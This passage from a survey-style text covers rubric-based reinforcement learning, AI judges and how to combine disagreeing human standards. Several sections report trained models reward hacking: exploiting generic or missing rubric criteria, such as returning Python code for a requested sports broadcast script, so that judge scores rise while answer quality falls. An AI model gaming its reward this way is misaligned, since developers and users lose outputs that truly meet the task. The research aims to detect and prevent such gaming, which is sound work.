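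It also does not detect missing criteria, because it measures how well the model has learned the rubric. With the strong judge, it kept improving until the end of training, including in the medical run in which graders without a rubric rated the final answers worse.

Rubric Dropout changes the reward instead. At each training step, it randomly removes some of the criteria and scores all the answers to a question on the rest. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion then earns points only some of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers to separate test questions.

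Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Over steps 400 to 600, Claude's score averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% when training dropped about half the criteria. In science, the averages were 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it. Dropping about 60% of the criteria, which was tested only in medicine, gave 27.7%, slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what matters.

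Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria reward almost the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. A version called Block Dropout removes similar criteria as a group, so all three are removed half the time. It raised Claude's average score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the field and the size of the model.

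Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from it. Nearly all the results come from single training runs. Like the stopping signal, dropout addresses judge errors but not missing criteria, since removing criteria at random can't add new ones.

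### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find and fix omissions and loose wording in a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the revision has kept the valid criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia got full marks under the original rubric, and the repaired rubric caught the error.

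Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The best earlier method for writing rubrics reached 74.0% and RubricArmor 77.1%. The gain didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

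The flawed answers were essential. When the first model only described possible faults instead of writing a flawed answer, accuracy was 71.7%, and on two of the nine test sets the rubrics did worse than before the repairs. A model that criticises its own rubric without an example answer may add criteria that penalise good answers.

The repaired rubrics also gave the best result in training in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models and five measures, including every comparison that corrected for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues fairly call this indirect evidence against reward hacking, since they compared the finished models but did not track whether score and quality separated during training. The method addresses missing and vague criteria, but not a judge that misreads clear ones.

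### Updating the rubric as the model changes

Repairing a rubric before training can only fix faults that a person or model anticipated. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, notes that fixed rubrics don't adapt as the model finds new evidence and behaviour. According to Chen and colleagues, *DR Tulu* keeps adding negative rules for the kinds of reward hacking that appear during training.

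*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the highest-scoring answer at each step with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the comparison shows that the answer got credit it didn't deserve, a judge model rewrites the criterion or adds a veto. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only "a script". The model being trained returned Python code and got the credit, so the system added a requirement that the script be for a broadcast.

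With fixed rubrics, the trained model's win rate against GPT-4.1's reference answers peaked around step 100 and then fell. With CARE, the win rate was still rising near the end of the 300 steps and finished at 47%. This comparison may overstate how well CARE works, since GPT-4.1 also wrote the references used to update the rubrics. But CARE also beat fixed rubrics on three separate benchmarks.

Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the system's decisions about undeserved credit when it had a reference answer, but only 67.1% when it didn't. Without reference answers, the repairs did more harm than good on two of the three benchmarks. CARE mainly closes gaps in the rubric, although a more exact criterion can also be easier for the judge to apply.

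When the rubric changes during training, the score may fall while the answers improve. In an example from *HarnessRL* (2026), the rubric score fell from 100.0 to 32.8 between steps 130 and 260, while a separate measure of quality rose from 58.1 to 61.0. The paper attributes the fall to the new criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) tries to limit such changes by revising criteria in response to the model's errors while preserving the original rubric's purpose.

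Each of these repairs depends on a model's judgment of what counts as a fault. That isn't a problem for clear factual errors, such as placing Paris in Asia. But for the science answers that had become fuller and less focused, a repair system following GPT-5.6-luna's preferences would probably add a criterion against the extra material, while one following DeepSeek-V4-Pro's might reward it.

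## Testing AI judges when human raters disagree

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna reached opposite verdicts on the same science answers, so a developer who wants to use one has to decide which to trust. Developers usually decide by comparing judge models with people. Several people rate each item in a sample, and the developer reduces their ratings to a single "gold" label, typically the majority choice or the median. The developer then considers the judge that agrees most with the gold labels to be the best.

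Gold labels set by majority vote suit tasks where each item has one right rating that people sometimes miss, because the vote removes most careless mistakes. But these labels hide whether a rater found two ratings reasonable and whether the raters held different standards.

### One rating or every reasonable rating

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items that a rater could reasonably rate in more than one way. Most rating tasks use forced choice, where each rater must pick exactly one option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every option the rater finds reasonable.

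Suppose 100 people have to mark the comment "Only an idiot would park there" as toxic or not toxic. Fifteen of them find only "toxic" reasonable, 25 find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 60 find both reasonable. Under forced choice, the result depends on what those 60 do when they can't decide:

| Habit of the 60 | Recorded as toxic | Recorded as not toxic | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick "toxic" | 75 | 25 | toxic |
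| Toss a coin | about 45 | about 55 | probably not toxic |
| Always pick "not toxic" | 15 | 85 | not toxic |

The raters hold the same views about the comment in every row. If they gave response sets instead, 75 raters would include "toxic" and 85 would include "not toxic", regardless of their habits.

Write t for the probability that someone who finds both ratings reasonable picks "toxic". The recorded share is then

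share recorded as toxic = 0.15 + 0.60 × t.

Working out the response sets from the recorded share requires knowing t. A 45% share could come from this panel with t = 1/2, where most people would accept either label. It could also come from a panel that disagrees about the standard, with 45 people who find only "toxic" reasonable and 55 who find only "not toxic" reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues also extend their model to cover rater errors, so a recorded rating can reflect a person's interpretation, a forced selection and a mistake. If the 60 always pick "not toxic" and 10% of all raters then click the wrong button, the recorded share rises from 15% to 22% on average. Collecting more ratings can average out random slips, but not a shared habit of picking "not toxic".

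They prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task has an option for every possible set. A toxicity task can meet this condition by adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it when both other ratings are reasonable. The condition is harder to meet with a five-point scale, which has 31 possible response sets.

### How a gold label can select the wrong judge

Suppose the 60 undecided raters always pick "not toxic", and the developer compares two judge models by asking each about the comment many times. Judge J has the same response sets as the raters but picks "toxic" whenever both ratings are reasonable, so it answers "toxic" 75% of the time. Judge K's response set contains only "toxic" 15% of the time and only "not toxic" the rest of the time. K exactly reproduces the raters' recorded 15–85 split, so the usual validation selects K.

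Suppose a platform wants to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. It should remove this comment, since 75% of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label. J would remove it, but K would leave it up.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 tasks that involved rating properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked commercial models for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers simulated the human response sets under different assumptions about how people break ties. They then selected judges using various agreement measures and tested them on filtering content and estimating how common a property is.

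Judges selected using forced-choice validation performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets, according to the published version of the paper, which covers nine models. In a toxicity example from an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh, although Mistral Small was the best judge when measured against response sets. Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were.

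The usual method did select the same judge as the direct test on one task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The experiment used simulated human response sets, so it shows how much harm tie-breaking could do, but not how much it does in practice.

When a developer already has forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of rating for a small part of the data. In their experiments, 100 paired ratings were enough to estimate people's tie-breaking habits and select judges almost as well as complete response sets would. If only forced choices are available, it helps to compare whole distributions instead of gold labels. The best such measure was

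Σ h × log(h/j),

where h is the share of people who chose an option, j is the share of the judge's answers that chose it, and the sum runs over all options. It heavily penalises a judge that almost never gives a rating many people gave. It did nearly as well as response sets until roughly 20% to 30% of the people who picked the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. In the parking example with the "not toxic" habit, that figure is 60 out of 85, or 71%.

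### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can also mislead when one rating is much more common than the others. Suppose two judges check 100 replies for refusals. Each reports one refusal, but they pick different replies. They agree on 98 of the 100, though they never agree that a reply is a refusal.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept giving the same proportion of each rating. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

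κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here both judges would assign "no refusal" by chance with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and both would assign "refusal" with probability 0.01 × 0.01. So pₑ = 0.9802 and κ = (0.98 − 0.9802)/0.0198, or about −0.01, which means their agreement is no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is similar but works for any number of raters. It can also count ratings of 1 and 8 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 7 and 8. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The two judges disagree on 2% of replies, and if we shuffled their 200 verdicts into random pairs, about 1.99% of pairs would disagree. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.02/0.0199, again close to zero.

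Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found real examples of this in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They asked six judge models to assess replies about regulated advice, such as finance, and about violence and other overt harms. They then translated each exchange into five other languages and checked whether the verdicts changed. For refusals in the advice group, Gemma 3 27B's verdicts matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but alpha was 0.00.

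That zero doesn't show that Gemma can't recognise refusals, since there were almost none. In the violence group, where refusals were common, all six judges had an alpha of at least 0.86 for this criterion. They were less consistent about whether a reply was safe, with alpha ranging from 0.37 to 0.80 for violence and from 0.09 to 0.58 for advice. The advice range leaves out GPT-4o mini, whose alpha could not be calculated. Its safety verdicts matched 100% of the time, apparently because it gave every reply the same verdict. It had also written all the replies. The machine translation may have caused some of the other judges' changes in verdict.

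A judge can also change its verdict even when the input stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. The two models' majority verdicts agreed on 76% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.51. This is much better than the 98% agreement about refusals, because chance alone would produce only about 51% agreement here.

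Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, which scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. Either verdict may often have been reasonable, so the changes in verdict could partly reflect unstable tie-breaking. The majority verdict from 11 runs matched the majority verdict from 50 runs 95% of the time on average. Repetition makes the verdict more stable, but it can entrench a bias. For example, GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer shown on 21 of the 29 questions.

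### Examiners who agreed on the omission but not the mark

Trained experts can also disagree about what the grading rules require. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination to three examiners and 26 judge models. For each essay, every grader had the same question, official grading rules and model answer.

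The grading rules base marks on both the correctness of the conclusion and the quality of the reasoning. A correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 marks with unusable reasoning, 5 to 6 with acceptable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning. Three essays reached the correct conclusion about a company's liability but did not cite the decisive legal exception, Section 1023/1. The rules don't specify how to classify such an answer.

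| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

According to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, the graders all saw the omission and disagreed only about its category. The examiners' median mark for the first essay is 7, which does not reflect examiner A's objection. The mean is 5.3, which falls in the "acceptable" band that no examiner chose.

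Over all 15 essays, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models in the table. Without the three disputed essays, the figures were 0.73 and 0.79. The models' apparent advantage in consistency therefore comes almost entirely from one gap in the rules.

None of the 26 models reproduced examiner A's reading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues place 22 of them in or near the range of examiners B and C, three in the middle, and one, GPT-5.4 Nano, near A. They count a model as near B and C if its marks for the disputed essays averaged at least 5, although B and C gave marks of 6 to 8. The table suggests that some models gave intermediate marks that no examiner gave.

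A developer who selects a judge by its closeness to the median would discard one that agreed with A, since A's marks differ from the median by 6, 6 and 4. Dropping A from the panel would raise the examiners' alpha to 0.76, but it wouldn't settle what the rules require. The Bar Council could do that by stating the penalty for a missing citation. The study has only three disputed essays and one dissenter, too few to show how common the strict reading is among examiners.

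### When a judge seems to outperform people

An AI judge may look better than a human rater because it agrees with gold labels more than people agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways this comparison can be unfair. It re-examines three software benchmarks in which people rated code summaries, messages describing code changes, and code readability.

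Six people rated how well 400 messages described what had changed, on a scale from 0 to 4. They all gave the same score on only 8.5% of the messages, and their scores differed by at least two points on 45%.

A median smooths out individual raters' quirks, so it is easier to agree with than another person's rating. The second criterion was how well the messages explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages that people disputed most on this criterion, GPT-4's alpha with the median was 0.63, while the people's alpha with one another was 0.40. When He and colleagues then compared each person with the median of the other five, alpha was 0.57. The remaining difference of 0.06 could be due to chance.

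The other problem comes from selecting items because people disagreed about them. Suppose three raters each independently give the right yes-or-no answer 80% of the time. On the items where the first two disagree, exactly one of them is right, so each is right half the time. The third is still right 80% of the time and looks far better, but only because the items were selected for disagreement between the other two.

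He et al. tested for this with code summaries. When judging how well the most disputed summaries covered the code, GPT-4 Turbo had an alpha 0.43 higher than the human baseline. The researchers then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to select the disputed summaries. The human beat the baseline by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4 Turbo in the same test. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.43 lead is therefore no evidence that it judges these summaries better than people do.

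Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human baseline on each benchmark, though the difference for readability could be due to chance. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. Disagreement among raters doesn't explain all of the judges' errors. On code summaries whose coverage all three people had rated identically, the newer models reached an alpha of only 0.52 to 0.68.

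### Ambiguity collapse

A judge model that has to return one verdict may settle a question of interpretation without any sign that it has done so. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call it ambiguity collapse when a model picks one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle or dispute the meaning.

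In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", which a law required it to remove. Someone has to decide whether a brief allusion in a novel counts. If the model returns only yes or no, the librarians can't see what it counted as a depiction, or that the answer required a judgment.

In another example, the prompt asked safety judges whether each reply was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice in regulated fields unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. The other judges evidently interpreted "safe" differently. A developer could discover this disagreement from Haiku's one-line explanation, but not from a table of yes and no verdicts.

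People also decide for themselves what ambiguous terms mean, as the three bar examiners did. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because they apply one reading to a huge number of cases, because users may treat their answers as final, and because they lack the procedures that institutions use. A court, for example, gives reasons for its reading, and others can appeal. The claim about users is a conjecture, but the other two differences apply directly to judge models, which grade thousands of outputs with no appeal process.

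The harms Gur-Arieh and colleagues list include people losing the chance to deliberate and definite labels hiding borderline cases. A model's reading can also become entrenched if developers reuse its labels as the truth in later benchmarks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues illustrate these harms with examples but don't measure how often they occur. They accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful, and object only when the choice causes one of these harms.

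Validation against gold labels can encourage ambiguity collapse, because a judge gets no credit for reporting that two ratings are reasonable. Asking the judge for a response set would expose some of these cases. It wouldn't expose a reading the judge never considered, and for most of the 26 models, examiner A's reading might be one of those.

### The case for single labels

Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that response sets may cost more to collect than single labels, because considering every option takes more thought than picking one. But a clearly defined "maybe" option avoids much of that extra work, and a small sample rated both ways recovers much of the information that single labels miss. For factual questions that raters rarely find ambiguous, even that sample may be unnecessary.

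Developers also want a single number for ranking judges. He and colleagues propose one, called Human-Ceiling Agreement, that doesn't need gold labels. For each item, let C be the average distance between two human ratings, D the average distance between the judge's rating and the human ones, and R the distance expected from a judge that rates at random. Each item gets a weight w, equal to R − C or to zero if that is negative, and

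score = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C).

Random ratings score about 0, and the human reference scores 1. Suppose three people all give a summary 5 out of 5 and the judge gives it 4. If random ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, then R = 2, C = 0 and D = 1, so the judge scores 0.5 on that item. If the people give ratings of 1, 3 and 5, their ratings are further apart than random ratings would be on average, so the item gets no weight.

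This weighting makes comparison possible by mostly ignoring the disputed items. The most disputed half of the messages about reasons for code changes gets only 17% of the weight, so a judge could take the same side in every such dispute with little effect on its score. He et al. therefore recommend also reporting results separately for each level of human agreement, and keeping human review for disputed items.

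Many decisions are binary, such as whether to remove a comment or pass a candidate. This is the strongest argument for single labels, but people can make these decisions after collecting the ratings. Using the same response sets for the parking comment, a children's forum and a public archive could reach different decisions. The forum could remove any comment that at least half of the raters find reasonable to call toxic, which would include this one. The archive could keep it by removing only comments that fewer than half find reasonable to call not toxic. With only a gold label of "not toxic", the forum would have kept the comment without knowing that 75 of the 100 raters found "toxic" reasonable.

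## Combining several standards of correctness

The children's forum and the public archive could treat the parking comment differently because each was deciding only for itself. But people with different standards often have to share one output. A school can run only one exam timetable, and a developer often trains one chatbot for everybody. Someone then has to decide how a verifier should combine the standards.

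### What a verifier could enforce

Suppose n stakeholders hold the acceptance relations R1, ..., Rn for the same task. A verifier could accept:

- only outputs that all of them accept
- any output that at least one of them accepts
- outputs that at least k of them accept
- whatever a chosen authority accepts, regardless of the others

It could also report a separate verdict under each standard and leave the decision to somebody else.

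The first three options are one rule with different thresholds:

Aₖ(x) = the outputs y that are in Rᵢ(x) for at least k of the n stakeholders.

Raising k can only shrink the accepted set, so for every stakeholder, false acceptances fall or stay the same while false rejections rise or stay the same. No stakeholder sees a false acceptance when k = n, or a false rejection when k = 1.

In the timetable example, the exams office accepts all 24 timetables without a clash. The students also want exams with students in common kept out of neighbouring slots, which leaves 1313 and 3131. The staff want the third slot empty so that they can start marking, which leaves 1212 and 2121. Each party sees different mistakes:

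| Rule | Timetables accepted | Mistakes the office sees | Mistakes the students see | Mistakes the staff see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three accept | 0 | 24 false rejections | 2 false rejections | 2 false rejections |
| At least two accept | 4 | 20 false rejections | 2 false acceptances | 2 false acceptances |
| At least one accepts | 24 | none | 22 false acceptances | 22 false acceptances |
| The students decide | 2 | 22 false rejections | none | 2 of each kind |

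With separate verdicts, nobody could complain of a mistake, but the school would still have to pick a timetable. Separate verdicts work better when each user can act on a different one. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a content filter that gives each conversation two labels. One records whether someone tried to cause harm or obtain harmful material, and the other records whether harmful material appeared. A public chatbot might act only on the second label, while a company's security team might investigate attempts flagged by the first, even when the model refused.

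### Two standards that no timetable meets

The students and the staff can each write a perfect checker and find a timetable that passes it. But no timetable passes both checkers. Exams 1 and 2 share students, so the students need one in slot 1 and the other in slot 3, while the staff want slot 3 empty.

A verifier that enforces both standards will therefore reject everything, and a model trained on its verdicts will never receive a reward. More accurate checking won't help. The short proof is still useful because it shows that both sides should stop searching and change something. If the school added a fourth slot, for example, eight timetables would satisfy everyone, including 1414. If it can't, it could alternate yearly between the students' timetable and the staff's, though every other year each group would have to accept a timetable it considers wrong.

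### Voting on criteria or on verdicts

When standards overlap more than this, a majority vote seems a natural compromise. But the result can depend on what people vote about. Suppose three judges agree that an answer is acceptable only if it is both accurate and respectful:

| | Accurate? | Respectful? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
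| Majority | yes | yes | no |

When an answer must meet every criterion, it can pass if the judges vote on each criterion separately but fail if they vote on the verdict. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where one majority of judges may find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant broke it, while most of the judges find the defendant not liable. With three judges and three criteria, all three judges can reject an answer even though every criterion passes by two votes to one, because each judge thinks the answer fails a different criterion.

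The problem is not limited to majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no rule for combining yes-or-no judgments can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments that rational individuals could hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
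- Collective rationality: the group accepts every proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from its other judgments.

The theorem applies whenever two or more people judge two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim.

The example of the three judges shows why the result holds. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the group's verdict on a statement depends only on how many judges support it. "The answer is accurate", "the answer is respectful" and "the answer is not both" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it rejects "the answer is not both", so it must accept that the answer is both accurate and respectful. But that contradicts its rejection of "the answer is accurate".

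The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges if we add them in pairs, one who finds the answer both accurate and respectful and one who finds it neither. With an even number, half the judges can accept the answer and half reject it, so the group must accept both verdicts or neither. The result resembles Arrow's theorem about combining rankings, but List and Pettit's companion paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments: Two Impossibility Results Compared*, explains that neither theorem is a trivial consequence of the other.

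A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It can give up anonymity by letting a chairperson decide, or systematicity by voting only on the criteria and deriving the verdict from the results. The second option requires agreement on what the criteria are, but List and Pettit note that one person's premise may be another's conclusion.

A group can also leave some questions undecided. If it votes on k propositions and accepts only those with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, it never contradicts itself. For the three propositions "accurate", "respectful" and "both", acceptance requires more than two thirds of the votes. Fewer than a third of the judges then dissent from each result, so at least one judge agrees with all the results, and that judge's views are consistent. However, the group may reach no verdict on many answers.

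Finally, the conflict does not arise if the judges can be lined up so that, for every proposition, the supporters are on one side and the opponents on the other. Suppose one judge finds the answer accurate and respectful, another finds it accurate but not respectful, and a third finds it neither. Lining them up from lenient to strict meets this condition. The majority then always agrees with the middle judge, so its judgments are consistent if that judge's are.

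List and Pettit do not discuss rubrics, but the same conflict can arise when several judges mark an answer against one. Suppose three judges use the ibuprofen rubric, which has a pass mark of 0.7, and all agree that an answer makes no unsupported claim and does not mention paracetamol. Judge 1 also credits it with explaining the risk and suggesting asking a pharmacist, which gives 12/14. Judge 2 credits only the explanation (9/14), and judge 3 credits only the suggestion (7/14). The answer passes with 12/14 if the developer takes the majority mark on each criterion, but it fails if the developer takes the majority of the judges' pass-or-fail verdicts, because judges 2 and 3 both score it below 0.7.

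Averaging avoids this conflict. The score is a weighted sum, so the developer gets 0.67 whether they average the marks or the scores. But the average treats both disputed criteria as two-thirds met, which none of the judges believes.

### Choosing a jury

In the lease example, the makeup and size of a panel decided the verdict. Developers often leave both to chance by taking the majority label from whoever happened to annotate the data. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice explicit, using a system that learns from rated comments to predict how each annotator would rate a new one. A moderator specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and reports a typical result. It also shows who would dissent and finds the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

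Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the juries implied by a large existing dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. They changed 14% of the decisions. The researchers' system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everybody.

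The 14% is good evidence that the makeup of a jury matters, but without a standard that everyone accepts, we can't tell whether the new decisions were better. The system also only predicts the jurors' votes, so a person counted as voting to remove a comment has never seen it and might have voted the other way.

Later work applies a similar idea to training language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes projects that train a separate reward model for each group of annotators. Another approach trains a small set of reward models whose combined choices match those of the whole population, so nobody has to define the groups first. A system can then use the reward model that best fits the user or present several answers.

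### How preference training counts votes

Most developers still train with a single reward model, which involves a voting rule whether or not they choose one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose it deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' views. They give an example with 23 voters, which we can read as annotators ranking three replies:

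| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known rules pick three different winners:

- The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
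- Ranked pairs compares the replies two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, A's win over B, and B comes first.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two replies and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward r to each reply so that, as closely as possible,

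Pr[an annotator prefers y to z] = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))).

Halpern and colleagues explain that this amounts to a Borda count in an idealised case, where comparisons are unlimited and each reply's reward can be set freely. The replies then rank by how often a random annotator prefers them to a randomly drawn alternative, so training would favour C in the example. Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The replies then rank by how many pairwise contests they win, and all three tie with one win each.

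A Borda count favours replies that most people find tolerable over those that some love and others hate. This may suit a chatbot with a broad audience, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. Near-copies can also change the winner, which is a defect that matters for language models. Suppose the model also produces a slightly worse paraphrase of B, which all 23 voters rank just below B. B now beats one more reply on every ballot and gains 23 points, while C gains 10. B therefore wins by 47 to 35, although nobody has changed their mind about the original replies. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that have many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how to measure closeness.

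A reward model can score one reply above another even when everyone prefers the other. It scores every reply with the same parameters, and the parameter values that best fit the other comparisons may reverse the order of that pair. Researchers have proved that this can happen with simple linear reward models and some richer ones, but the proofs don't show how often it happens.

A single comparison also doesn't show how strongly an annotator feels. If each annotator compares only one pair, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing views. A developer who wants to avoid answers that half the users hate can't tell these cases apart. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough under some assumptions.

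Another response to a cycle is to pick a reply at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would beat the mixture on average. For the 23 voters, this rule, called a maximal lottery, chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Against C, for instance, A loses by seven votes and B wins by three, so the lottery's average margin is (−7 × 3 + 3 × 7)/11 = 0. Nash learning from human feedback trains models towards such a lottery. An auditor could not tell from one reply whether a model follows the rule, because the rule allows all three.

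### Agreement across divided groups

Some projects look for outputs that opposing groups both accept. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, publishes a note only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

A simple rule of this kind requires a majority in every group. Suppose 70 students and 30 staff vote on two proposals for a school's rules. The first gets votes from 60 students and 5 staff, and the second from 45 students and 20 staff. Both have 65 votes, but only the second has a majority in each group. This is the "all accept" rule applied to groups instead of individuals, so it can also reject every option, for example when no proposed timetable has a majority among both students and staff.

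Anthropic tried this approach in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on principles for a model, submitting more than 1,100 statements and casting more than 38,000 votes. The resulting "public constitution" consisted of statements with enough support within the opinion groups identified from the votes.

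A language model can also write a new statement for a group to consider. The Habermas machine (Tessler et al., 2024) drafts one from the participants' written opinions and revises it after they criticise it.

Both methods can lead people to agree on wording while still disagreeing about what it requires. He and colleagues point out that ambiguity helps lawmakers agree, because each can vote for the meaning they prefer. They criticise some of the public constitution's principles as too vague to follow, such as one about choosing the "most acceptable" response. People on both sides could support that principle and still disagree about every response it is supposed to judge.

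### When models read one specification differently

The dispute returns when someone has to apply the agreed text. He et al. adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, and asked five judge models whether replies in real conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the judges disagreed in more than 85% of conversations.

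He and colleagues then borrowed a remedy from law, where courts follow established principles for interpreting statutes. They took the five rules with the most disagreement and told all the judges to interpret them in the same way, for instance narrowly or according to their purpose. This usually made the verdicts more consistent, though for some rules only a few of the 12 interpretive strategies helped.

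OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document about how its models should behave, leaves similar room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check 5,000 responses against the spec. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Claude found problems in 48.1% of the responses and o3 in 35.5%.

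In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. Claude judged that leaving out two established theories violated the requirement to be factual, while o3 judged that the response complied because it contained nothing false. Both had read the same document, and a person could defend either reading.

Changing only the rule for combining the three judges' verdicts made a large difference. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked at requests on which five OpenAI models had responded very differently. All five models failed on 9.7% of these requests when a response needed approval from at least two judges, and on 49.4% when it needed approval from all three.

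Some of these failures may come from principles that conflict, as the students' and staff's standards did. For example, a user might ask for information that could be dangerous but also useful for legitimate research. Giving the information may break a safety principle, while refusing may break the instruction to assume good intentions. The failure of five models is a good reason to re-read the specification, but it doesn't prove that no compliant response exists, whereas the argument about slot 3 did prove that no compliant timetable existed.

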